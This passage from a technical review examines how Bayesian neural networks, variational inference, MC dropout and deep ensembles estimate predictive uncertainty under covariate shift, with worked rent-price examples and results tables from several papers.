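Modellers usually choose these settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets averaged over the prior. The targets therefore influence the width through the settings. *Regression* illustrates this with data from a process with $\ell=1$ and a noise level of 0.1. Forcing $\ell=0.3$ lowered the fitted noise to 0.00005 and made the intervals grow rapidly away from each point. Forcing $\ell=3$ raised the noise to 0.89, because real variation was then fitted as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings, but it uses only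 the training data, so it can't show whether the function varies at the same rate elsewhere.

### Kernels from very wide networks

The output of a hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its units. If the prior weights are independent and their variance is inversely proportional to the layer's width, this sum approaches a normal distribution as the width grows, by the central limit theorem. The outputs at any set of inputs are then jointly normal, so an infinitely wide Bayesian network is a Gaussian process. Its kernel depends on the activation function and the prior variances of the weights.

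D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, used this correspondence to examine exact posteriors. For one hidden layer of ReLU units and $d$ inputs, setting the two arguments of their kernel equal gives the prior variance

$$k(x,x)=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2\lVert x\rVert^2}{d}\right),$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the scaled prior variances of the weights and biases. This variance grows with distance from the origin, wherever the data are. The covariance between two inputs depends on their lengths and the angle between them, so a training point can reduce uncertainty at a distant input in the same direction.

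With the squared exponential kernel, the variance is a constant minus a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning compare that sum to a density estimate, which explains why the variance is high where data are rare. The comparison fails for the ReLU kernel, since its prior variance isn't constant and its covariance doesn't measure distance. In their two-dimensional regression tests, the ReLU network's uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay. When the training points formed two concentric rings, the uncertainty stayed low in the empty spaces at the centre and between the rings.

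They also sampled finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but computationally intensive way to draw weights from the posterior, and found similar patterns at moderate widths, so the result was not an artefact of infinite width. Networks with cosine activations behaved much like the squared exponential kernel. Networks of Gaussian-shaped units did so only near the origin. Their prior variance fades further out, so their intervals eventually narrow with distance.

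*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) explains this contrast more generally. A prior is stationary if its covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs, as with the squared exponential. Common activations such as ReLU and the sigmoid produce non-stationary priors, but periodic activations can produce stationary ones, so that predictions return to the prior away from the data.

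Uncertainty outside the training data depends on the weight prior as well as the activation function. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network with two priors, only one of which scaled the variance by width. Both versions matched the data well but gave very different uncertainty outside it. Several methods tune the weight prior to imitate a chosen Gaussian process, but only over a region that the user must specify. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that the network may be overconfident or too uncertain outside this region, and proposes trainable periodic activations as a remedy.

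Intervals can also widen without limit and still be too narrow. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the variance of a finite Bayesian ReLU network grows quadratically with distance, so its standard deviation grows only linearly. In classification, this leaves the network overconfident far from the data. The paper adds a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows cubically beyond it, without changing the predicted mean. In regression, the right growth rate depends on the unknown function. For the straight-line model and a true function of $x+0.2x^2$, the bias is 4.8 predicted standard deviations at $x=5$ and 10.4 at $x=10$. Even cubic variance growth would eventually be too slow for this function, because the standard deviation would grow as $x^{1.5}$ while the bias grows as $x^2$.

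### Two hypotheses and a warranted certainty

People often use epistemic uncertainty to flag inputs unlike the training data. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that Bayesian inference by itself gives no reason to expect this to work. In their thought experiment, a model can represent only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. The training data come from $g$, with inputs drawn from a limited range. With enough data, the posterior puts practically all its weight on $g$, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including far outside that range.

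In the rent example, let $g$ be €20 per square metre and $h$ be €22, with noise of €100. At 60 square metres, the two functions differ by €120, and data from twenty such flats typically favour $g$ by nearly two million to one. At 150 square metres, the functions differ by €300, but the posterior standard deviation is only about 20 cents.

Real networks can represent many functions that fit the data but disagree in regions without data, and the prior determines how much weight those functions receive. The ReLU results weaken the argument that a network's flexibility is enough to produce disagreement in those regions.

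The thought experiment is less damaging for predictive intervals than for detection, because if $g$ really holds at 150 square metres, the narrow interval there is correct. The narrow interval is a problem when the true function is neither $g$ nor $h$, for example if rents rise more slowly above 100 square metres. D'Angelo and Henning exclude that case by assuming that the model contains the true function.

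They also argue that generalising well can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. On periodic data, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on withheld points, compared with 0.029 for a squared exponential kernel. It also had a higher marginal likelihood. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the data, so it couldn't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Whether those narrow intervals are appropriate depends on whether the periodic pattern continues, which can't be determined from the training data.

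Distance-based kernels also have difficulties with images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on pairs of handwritten digits, with labels of −1 and 1 as regression targets. With the ReLU kernel, uncertainty was much lower for one unfamiliar image of clothing than for one test digit. The squared exponential kernel predicted the digits more accurately but did not excel at detecting unfamiliar images. Some clothing images were closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were, so no length scale could separate all the clothing from all the test digits.

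### Weights that the training data never touch

A prior can also do harm by leaving too much uncertainty in the weights. Suppose the rent database has an unused column that is zero for every training flat, and a software fault later fills it with twos. During training, the network multiplies its weights for this column by zero, so they have no effect on the likelihood and their posterior is the same as their prior.

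In a linear model, the fault affects only the width of the predictive interval. If the column's weight has prior variance $s^2$, the fault adds $4s^2$ to the predictive variance. The predictive mean doesn't change, because the weight is as likely to be negative as positive.

In a network with ReLU units, the mean also shifts. For example, a unit might receive an input of 1 from the other columns and add €500 to the rent. If the unused weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the fault adds a random amount with standard deviation 2 to the unit's input. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so the unit's average contribution rises to €698, with a standard deviation of €744. That standard deviation is nearly four times the €198 bias, so the interval widens by much more than the mean shifts.

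If 100 similar units that add €5 each replace that unit, their biases still add up to €198, but their independent random parts partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of €74. With noise of €100, the total predicted standard deviation is €124, and 95% intervals contain only about 68% of rents. The same mechanism can make intervals far too wide or too narrow, depending on how the units combine.

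*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) identified this mechanism and proves that it applies to more than unused columns. If all training inputs have the same projection on some direction, rotating the coordinates turns that direction into a constant column, and the corresponding combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the result applies to directions on which all the small patches have the same projection.

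Ordinary training usually avoids the problem because it approximates the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. When a weight affects no training prediction, only the prior determines its MAP value, and a zero-centred prior has its maximum at zero. The corrupted column therefore has no effect on the MAP network's predictions, but it would also have no effect if its new values carried real information.

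The experiments were in classification, so they measure accuracy and stated probabilities rather than intervals. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior with HMC and compared the averaged predictions with a MAP network. For handwritten digits and a fully connected network, accuracy was as follows:

| Test images | MAP | Bayesian average (HMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
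| Rescaled | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Stripe added | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |

On clean photographs, a larger Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate than MAP. But under the strongest pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for MAP.

Two further checks support the explanation. Along directions in which the digit images barely vary, the sampled weights followed their prior distribution almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Izmailov and colleagues then added noise along the 50 directions of least variation, which hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected MAP. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both similarly.

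*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) later reported the same pattern. HMC generally had the worst accuracy on corrupted photographs, and a learned sampler whose predictions resembled those of HMC was competitive under mild corruption but did very badly as corruption increased. Ensembles and other approximate methods often avoid this problem because they stay close to MAP solutions.

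Lower accuracy would matter less if confidence fell with it. Izmailov and colleagues reported log-likelihood and expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On corrupted photographs, the Bayesian networks scored better than MAP on average on both measures, though they were often less accurate. Under severe corruption they scored much worse than deep ensembles, and on the strongest pixelation and impulse noise they also scored worse than MAP. Averaging over weights therefore lowered confidence usefully in some cases but didn't reliably keep it in line with accuracy. Calibration error is also unsigned, so it doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

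### Priors that suppress unseen directions

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to shrink the prior where the inputs did not vary. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction with no variation in training, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so corruption in that direction has little effect.

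For a convolutional network on noisy digits, this prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. On corrupted photographs, it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and calibration error. It helped little with brightness and fog corruptions on the digits, which shift the average pixel value. A uniform shift changes a filter's output by the shift times the sum of the filter's weights, so Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior that keeps this sum small. The second prior substantially improved accuracy on both corruptions.

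Such priors also make intervals narrower. In the linear version of the rent example, the fault would add $4\epsilon$ to the variance instead of $4s^2$. That is right for a software fault, which has no bearing on rents. But if the column recorded a feature absent from all the training flats, such as a private garden, the interval would barely widen even though the feature's true effect could be large. The prior assumes that new directions don't matter, and this assumption cannot be checked against the training data.

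The EmpCov prior can also fail along directions that varied in the training data. Izmailov and colleagues tested it on digits with ten added pixels that matched the label perfectly in training but not at test time. Since these pixels varied strongly in training, the prior allowed them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy was 90.8% with an ordinary Gaussian prior and 87.0% with EmpCov, and its log-likelihood was −0.60 and −1.15, respectively.

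### A prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, take the opposite approach and let the prior respond to the unfamiliar input. In a standard Bayesian network, the posterior over the weights is the same for every new input. The width can still vary, as the term $x^2v$ shows, but the arrival of an unusual input makes no weight more uncertain. Slavutsky and Blei replace the fixed prior with one that depends on the training inputs and the new input $x_*$:

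$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x_*) \propto \exp\int\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\log p(y\mid x_*,\theta)\right]dy.$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the final layer. The integral runs over possible targets, so the formula doesn't require observed targets. In binary classification, the integral becomes a sum over the two labels. If the network assigns probability $p$ to one label, the term for the new input $x_*$ is $\log p+\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.5$. The prior therefore favours weights that give the two labels similar probabilities at $x_*$.

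In regression the effect is different. Slavutsky and Blei use a normal density with variance 1 and integrate over a range of targets. If the range has length $R$ and midpoint $m$, the term for $x_*$ works out, apart from a constant, as

$$-\frac{R}{2}\bigl(f_\theta(x_*)-m\bigr)^2.$$

The new term pulls the prediction towards the middle of the range. If the output is linear in $\theta$, the term also acts like additional data at $x_*$ and so reduces the exact posterior variance there. In the straight-line example, with targets integrated from −2 to 2, adding it lowers the epistemic standard deviation at $x=5$ from 0.69 to 0.40. The term alone can't widen a regression interval in this setting, so any extra width must come from how the method approximates the posterior.

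That approximation uses a second network, which takes a summary of the training inputs and the features of $x_*$ and outputs a mean and variance for each final-layer weight. Training it requires examples of shifted inputs, which are usually unavailable, so Slavutsky and Blei create *synthetic environments* by repeatedly drawing small samples from the training data with replacement. By chance, some samples have an unusual mix of inputs. The training objective adds up the results across environments and penalises differences between them.

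Slavutsky and Blei prove that, when inputs are grouped into bins and enough samples are drawn, at least one sample will probably resemble the test distribution. The main result assumes that every bin in the test data also occurs in the training data, and the number of samples needed can be huge. Suppose 20% of training flats are large and the share rises to 80% in later listings. A random sample of 20 training flats contains at least 16 large ones about once in 70 million draws. Slavutsky and Blei used 30 environments with samples of 20 in their synthetic tests, and 10 environments with samples of 50 on real regression data.

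The synthetic regression test used training inputs from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs from 0 to 1. The true function was a straight line, with noise that grew with the input. The paper's method had a root-mean-square error of 0.068, compared with 0.081, 0.110 and 0.488 for three methods that base uncertainty on distance or density. The paper also reports that only its method's intervals followed the true growth in noise, judging this from plots rather than from coverage.

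A synthetic classification test left a gap in the middle of the input range. The proposed method was more uncertain in the gap than at the edges, as it should have been. Its calibration error was 0.011, against 0.018 to 0.099 for the other methods, two of which were more uncertain at the edges than in the gap.

Slavutsky and Blei tested their method on three real regression datasets, covering Boston house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. They used a clustering algorithm to split each dataset into two groups by its inputs. The more spread-out group supplied 90% of the training data, and the other supplied 90% of the test data. Their method had the lowest average error on all three datasets, but they reported neither coverage nor interval width. They also chose every method's settings to minimise error, and didn't compare their method with the same network using a fixed prior. The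 method seems to predict better under these shifts, but we can't tell from these results whether its intervals widened or whether the new prior caused the improvement.

A tenth of the training data came from the group that dominated the test set, so these tests concern sparse regions rather than empty ones. Synthetic environments suit that kind of shift because resampling can make rare inputs common, but it can't create inputs that never occurred. Slavutsky and Blei motivate their prior with a variable that is constant in training and varies afterwards, yet resampling such training data never changes that variable's value.

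## Variational inference, dropout and ensembles

Sampling from the exact posterior takes too much computation for most networks, so practitioners use methods that need less, most commonly mean-field variational inference, MC dropout and deep ensembles. Each produces several predictions for one input, and their spread supplies the epistemic part of the interval.

### What each method trains and samples

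*Mean-field variational inference* (MFVI) replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, in which every weight has its own normal distribution and all the weights are independent. Training adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. At every step it draws a set of weights, computes the predictions, and changes the means and standard deviations to increase

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

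where $\theta$ denotes the weights and $p$ on the right is their prior. The first term is high when the sampled weights fit the training targets. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. To make a prediction, the method draws many sets of weights from $q$ and averages the results.

For the Bayesian straight line with its single slope, this procedure recovers the exact posterior variance $v$. Errors appear when the posterior weights are correlated. If two weights have a joint normal posterior with correlation −0.9, the best independent approximation gives each weight a standard deviation that is only 44% of the true value.

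MC dropout trains an ordinary network but switches off each hidden unit with probability $p$ at every training step. It keeps switching units off at random when it makes predictions. In a network with one hidden layer, the resulting spread has a simple formula. If unit $i$ adds $c_i(x)$ to the prediction on average, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i(x)^2.$$

If 100 units each contribute €12 to a predicted rent of €1,200 and the dropout rate $p$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is €40. If 400 units each contribute €3 instead, the prediction is the same but the standard deviation is €20. In any region where all the contributions double, the standard deviation doubles too, whether or not the training data covered that region.

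A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random weights, usually with the Gaussian likelihood loss. Prediction is deterministic, and the spread arises because each training run can settle on a different function. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that several benchmarks favour deep ensembles over approximate Bayesian methods, although the advantage narrows once the members are well calibrated. Some ensembles, such as the one Tangsali and colleagues tested, output only means, so their spread leaves out the noise term.

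Variational inference, dropout and ensembles do not compare a new input with the training inputs. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2026) describes each method as a distribution over weights that does not change with the input. For an ensemble, this distribution gives each trained network equal probability.

This is also true of an exact posterior over weights, so it is not a fault in itself. But the approximations affect whether the sampled functions agree at the training data and differ elsewhere.

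### Two theorems about the gap between clusters

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that MFVI and MC dropout can't always produce this pattern. Their theorems cover the variance of the predicted function $f$, excluding noise, in regression networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units.

The theorem for MFVI covers any distribution in which all weights and biases are independent and normal. Take two inputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$, and a third input $\mathbf{r}$ on the straight line segment between them. Then

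$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf{r})]\le \mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf{p})]+\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf{q})]$$

if either of these conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and $\mathbf{r}$ is closer to the origin than both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$.
- The segment crosses the plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle, for some input $x_d$, and $\mathbf{r}$ is closer to that plane than both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$.

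With MC dropout, the variance is a convex function of the input, provided the method drops hidden units but not inputs. Along any line segment in input space, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two endpoints. This holds regardless of where the origin is.

Suppose the rent data contain only studios of about 35 square metres and family flats of about 85, and the network's input is floor area minus 60. The epistemic standard deviation is €20 in both clusters. At 60 square metres, MFVI can have a variance of at most $400+400$, which is a standard deviation of €28. For MC dropout the limit is €20. With a noise standard deviation of €100, the total can't exceed €104 with either method, however wrong the prediction in the gap is. A different prior or optimiser would not raise these limits, because they apply to every distribution of the stated kind.

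The origin matters for MFVI because the uncertainty in a unit's input grows with distance from zero. Standard preprocessing subtracts the mean from each input, which often puts a central gap close to the origin. If the network received the raw floor area, both clusters would lie on the same side of zero and the theorem would not apply. But Foong, Burt and colleagues also tried random pairs of clusters in five dimensions, where the theorem gives no bound, and MFVI still failed to show extra uncertainty between them.

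The proof starts from the formula for the network,

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b,$$

where $\psi$ is the ReLU function and $a_i(x)$, the input to unit $i$, is linear in $x$. Hold the first-layer weights fixed. Because the output weights are independent, their variances simply add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex. The sum of these terms is also convex, and a convex function that is low at two points is low between them. This completes the argument for MC dropout, whose first-layer weights are fixed.

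In MFVI the first-layer weights vary too, so the variance gains a term that need not be convex. On the segments the theorem covers, however, each unit's output has no more variance at $\mathbf{r}$ than at one of the endpoints. That endpoint is $\mathbf{p}$ for some units and $\mathbf{q}$ for others, so the bound is the sum of the variances at $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$.

If the output weights were correlated, the formula would also contain covariance terms, which can be negative. These terms could cancel most of the variance at the data but not in the gap.

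### A kink that could be anywhere

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use functions that change slope at a kink to explain why correlation is needed. In the rent example, suppose the predicted rent is €700 up to some floor area and then rises in a straight line. Family flats of 85 square metres rent for €1,700. A kink at 45 square metres with a slope of €25 per square metre fits both clusters, and so does a kink at 65 with a slope of €50. At 60 square metres, the first function gives €1,075 and the second €700.

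An interval that reflected both possibilities would be wide in the gap. But the slope has to change with the kink. If the two vary independently, some samples combine the kink at 45 with the slope of €50 and predict €2,700 for a family flat, while others combine the kink at 65 with the slope of €25 and predict €1,200. Training can avoid these errors only by reducing the variation in the kink and the slope, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

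Foong, Li and colleagues isolated the cause using two clusters of points from a sine wave. When they fixed the first-layer weights of a ReLU network and gave the output weights independent distributions, the variance did not rise in the gap between the clusters. It did rise when they kept the first layer fixed but allowed the output weights to be correlated.

### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

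Low variance in a gap can come from the exact posterior rather than from the approximation. For the Bayesian straight line, the exact variance $\sigma^2+x^2v$ is lowest at zero even if there are no data near zero. The theorems therefore matter only if the exact posterior of a ReLU network becomes more uncertain in the gap.

To test this, Foong, Burt and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two synthetic clusters of points with two-dimensional inputs. They used HMC samples and the corresponding infinitely wide network as references. The two references agreed closely, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than near them. MFVI and MC dropout were about as confident between the clusters as at the data. Across the plotted area, including the corners outside the clusters, the standard deviation reached 8.55 with HMC, 1.19 with dropout and 0.39 with MFVI.

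They then divided the reference standard deviation by the approximate one at 300 points on a line through both clusters. The MFVI and dropout standard deviations were often too small by a factor of about ten between the clusters, and somewhat too large at the clusters.

An experiment in active learning, where a model chooses which points to label next, shows the practical consequences. The ship propulsion dataset has 14 inputs and 11,934 points. Each model started with five labelled points and then added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the point with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the final test error, scaled so that always predicting the mean would give about 1.

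| Method | One layer, widest first | One layer, random choice | Four layers, widest first | Four layers, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| MFVI | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing the points where MFVI gave the widest intervals was far worse than choosing at random. It selected no points from many clusters, including all those nearest the origin, and too many from clusters farther out. The widest intervals were in the wrong places, so multiplying all the intervals by a constant would not have helped.

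### Gap splits of standard datasets

Benchmarks usually select test points at random, so most have training points on every side. To change this, Foong, Li and colleagues designed *gap splits* and applied them to nine standard regression datasets. For each input variable in turn, they sorted the data by that variable, withheld the middle third as the test set and trained on the outer two thirds.

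The results changed drastically on two of the datasets, one on the energy efficiency of buildings and one on ship propulsion. The table shows average test log-likelihood, where higher is better. All networks have one hidden layer unless noted otherwise in the table.

| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Ship, random split | Ship, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network, ReLU | −1.02 | −67.8 | 5.75 | −886 |
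| MFVI, ReLU | −0.75 | −42.4 | 6.04 | −1,962 |
| MFVI, ReLU, two hidden layers | −0.72 | −23.4 | 5.88 | −1,119 |
| Variational inference with correlated weights, tanh | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

If the MFVI intervals were right on the random split and kept the same width in the gap, a score of −1,962 would mean that errors there were about 63 times the predicted standard deviation. The MAP network's intervals have a constant width by design, and MFVI did no better on the ship data, so its sampled weights seem to have added little width where it was needed. Log-likelihood depends on both accuracy and width, though, so the scores don't show exactly how much the intervals widened.

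The linearised Laplace approximation fits a correlated normal distribution around a trained network's weights and then treats the network as linear in those weights. It was competitive on the random splits and avoided the worst failures in the gaps. Full variational inference with correlated weights did even better in the ship gaps but fit the random split much worse.

On the other seven datasets, one-layer ReLU networks with MFVI lost at most 0.52 between the random and gap splits. Withholding the middle of a range hurts results only if the predictions there are wrong, so doing well on a gap split doesn't necessarily mean the intervals would have widened when needed.

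### What greater depth makes possible

The one-layer restrictions disappear in principle when a network has two hidden layers. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that, with either MFVI or MC dropout, a wide enough network of this depth can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function over any closed and bounded region.

For MFVI, the proof constructs a network whose early weights barely vary. Its last hidden layer has two units, one that outputs the desired mean and one that outputs the desired standard deviation, $\sqrt{h(x)}$. The output weight of the second unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds variance $h(x)$ without changing the mean. The network thus represents its epistemic variance as a learned function, much as a variance head represents noise. The construction shows that MFVI can represent the right variance function, but nothing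 in it makes the variance larger where data are missing.

If dropout also removes inputs at random, extra depth doesn't lift the restriction. The variance then can't be small at two inputs whose predicted means differ greatly.

In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue that independent weights are not a severe restriction in deep networks. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) extends the two-layer result from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution at each input. He also objects that the one-layer bound is weak when there are many inputs. For a general point inside a box centred on the origin, the bound is the sum of the variances at all the corners. A box with ten inputs has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows a variance inside of up to 1,024 times the corner average. The objection is correct for a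 general point, but the two-point bound still applies at the centre of the box, because the centre lies on a line between opposite corners.

Farquhar also trained networks on two clusters of 750 points each from a sine curve. With one hidden layer, MFVI showed little extra uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. With three layers, it showed significant extra uncertainty there, though less than HMC. He selected the balance between prior and data from a wide range of settings, so the example shows what a deep network can do rather than what it usually does.

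Foong, Burt and colleagues had less success with depth, as networks with up to ten hidden layers remained overconfident between the clusters. When they started training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in this gap, training removed that uncertainty. This suggests that the training objective is partly responsible for the overconfidence.

The disagreement comes partly from different settings. Foong, Burt and colleagues used small regression datasets and did not adjust the balance between prior and data, while much of Farquhar's broader evidence comes from image classifiers. The small datasets are the more relevant test for regression intervals. Farquhar accepts that a good approximation may exist without training finding it. Depth therefore removes a mathematical obstacle, but doesn't ensure that intervals widen reliably in gaps in the data.

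### Ensemble members beyond the data

Deep ensembles do not require the weights to be independent, because each member is a complete network whose weights were trained together. The width of their predictive intervals outside the training data depends on how the members extrapolate. Far enough from the data, the predictions of ReLU members become linear and separate at a rate set by the differences between their slopes.

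In the earlier example, rents rise by €20 per square metre up to 100 square metres and by €12 beyond, and the noise is €100. Five networks all predict €2,000 at 100 square metres, and their slopes beyond that size average €20 per square metre. Their average prediction for a flat of 150 square metres is therefore €3,000, which is €400 too high.

| Slopes of the five networks (€ per m²) | Spread at 150 m² | Total standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
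|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | €0 | €100 | 2% |
| 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | €71 | €122 | 5% |
| 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | €283 | €300 | 97% |

The average prediction has the same error in every row. The training data below 100 square metres contain no information about the lower slope above that size, so the good coverage in the last row is luck.

For classifiers, Ulmer and Cinà proved in *Know Your Limits* (2021) that uncertainty approaches a fixed value as one input grows without limit. The result covers single ReLU networks, ensembles and MC dropout, as long as every network's final linear function depends on every input. A softmax turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. As the outputs grow, these probabilities approach fixed values, and so do the uncertainty measures computed from them.

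A regression ensemble has no softmax, so its members' predictions continue to separate unless their slopes are equal, and the variance eventually grows with the square of the distance. The classifier theorem is therefore no reason to expect regression intervals to stop widening, although they may still widen too slowly or too fast.

### Errors that all members share

Let $e_m$ be the error of member $m$ relative to the true function, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these errors, which is the error of the ensemble's prediction. Writing $e_m=\bar e+(e_m-\bar e)$, squaring and averaging gives

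$$\underbrace{\bar e^{\,2}}_{\text{ensemble error}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m^2}_{\text{average member error}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(e_m-\bar e)^2}_{\text{spread}}.$$

Adding the same bias to every member changes $\bar e$ but leaves the spread unchanged. For example, when the slopes run from 18 to 22, the average squared error of the members is 165,000, of which 160,000 comes from the shared bias and 5,000 from the spread.

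The equation implies that, for a given average member error, more disagreement means a *smaller* ensemble error. Disagreement can therefore identify bad predictions only if the members' errors also grow where they disagree. Disagreement equals the ensemble's squared error only when each is half the average member error.

Members of an ordinary ensemble have the same architecture, training data and loss, so they are likely to share biases. Tangsali and colleagues warn that highly correlated members produce narrow intervals even when their common prediction is inaccurate.

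Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives what the spread measures in a simple case. Take linear models with more weights than training points, start them from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$, and train them until they fit every target. Training changes the weights only along directions in which the training inputs lie. Along all other directions, the initial weights survive. The ensemble variance at a new input $x_*$ is therefore

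$$\alpha^2\lVert P x_*\rVert^2,$$

where $Px_*$ is the part of the input that lies outside the directions of the training data.

If a software fault fills the unused column of the rent database with twos, this formula adds $4\alpha^2$ to the variance, so the ensemble does react to the unfamiliar input. But doubling $\alpha$ doubles the spread without changing the fit to any training point, so the size of the reaction comes from a training setting. Practical networks are not linear, and many use weight decay, which would shrink the surviving weights, so the formula is best taken as a warning about the scale of the spread.

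Young also considers ensembles of networks trained on many datasets to output the correct predictive distribution. As training succeeds, the members converge on the same distribution and their disagreement falls to zero, even though epistemic uncertainty remains. The total interval can still be right, because each member outputs a suitably wide distribution.

### Recent tests of disagreement against error

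Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on whether disagreement follows error. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), one of the more favourable studies, trained models of turbulent flow on one part of the input range and tested them on the rest. The largest error was not at the point farthest from the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty followed this pattern better than that of MC dropout or variational inference, whose uncertainty simply varied with distance. However, the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data.

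*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared the methods on tabular regression data under shift. Epistemic uncertainty rose most for the deep ensemble, followed by MC dropout and then BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that uses fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. A larger rise is better only if the prediction error increased correspondingly.

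Two studies of networks that predict the effects of a robot's or simulated agent's actions compared disagreement with error directly. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five networks had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. The correlation weakened when either the starting situation or the planned actions became less familiar.

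Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. Under familiar conditions, the networks' disagreement about the next step had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the physical prediction. When they made the floor slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its previous value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous value. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

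The slippery floor is closer to conditional shift than to covariate shift, because the same push now has a different result. The images showed the block's recent movement, so the networks could in principle have detected the change, but they made almost no use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes. Khan and Šiljak conclude that starting from more varied random weights would not solve the problem, since every ensemble member would still fail to use the same evidence.

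### Weights that depend on the input

Haq proposes functional distribution networks (FDN) so that the spread depends on the input. Small additional networks take the input, or the previous layer's output, and return a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. The main network samples its weights from these distributions, so an unfamiliar input can make the weights more uncertain.

The tests include data on aircraft-wing noise and power-plant output. Haq trained the models on the middle 60% of the data, ranked by one input, and tested them on the extremes. The reported error averages the squared errors of individual sampled predictions, so it already includes the predicted variance, which also inflates the reported correlations between variance and error. The table shows the rise in the squared error of the mean prediction, calculated by subtracting the rise in variance from the rise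 in reported error. A value of 1 equals the variance of the training targets.

| Method | Wing noise: rise in variance | Wing noise: rise in squared error | Power plant: rise in variance | Power plant: rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| MFVI | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| FDN reading the input | 19.4 | 5.9 | 2.92 | 0.49 |
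| FDN reading the previous layer | 28.5 | 0.3 | 2.13 | 0.69 |

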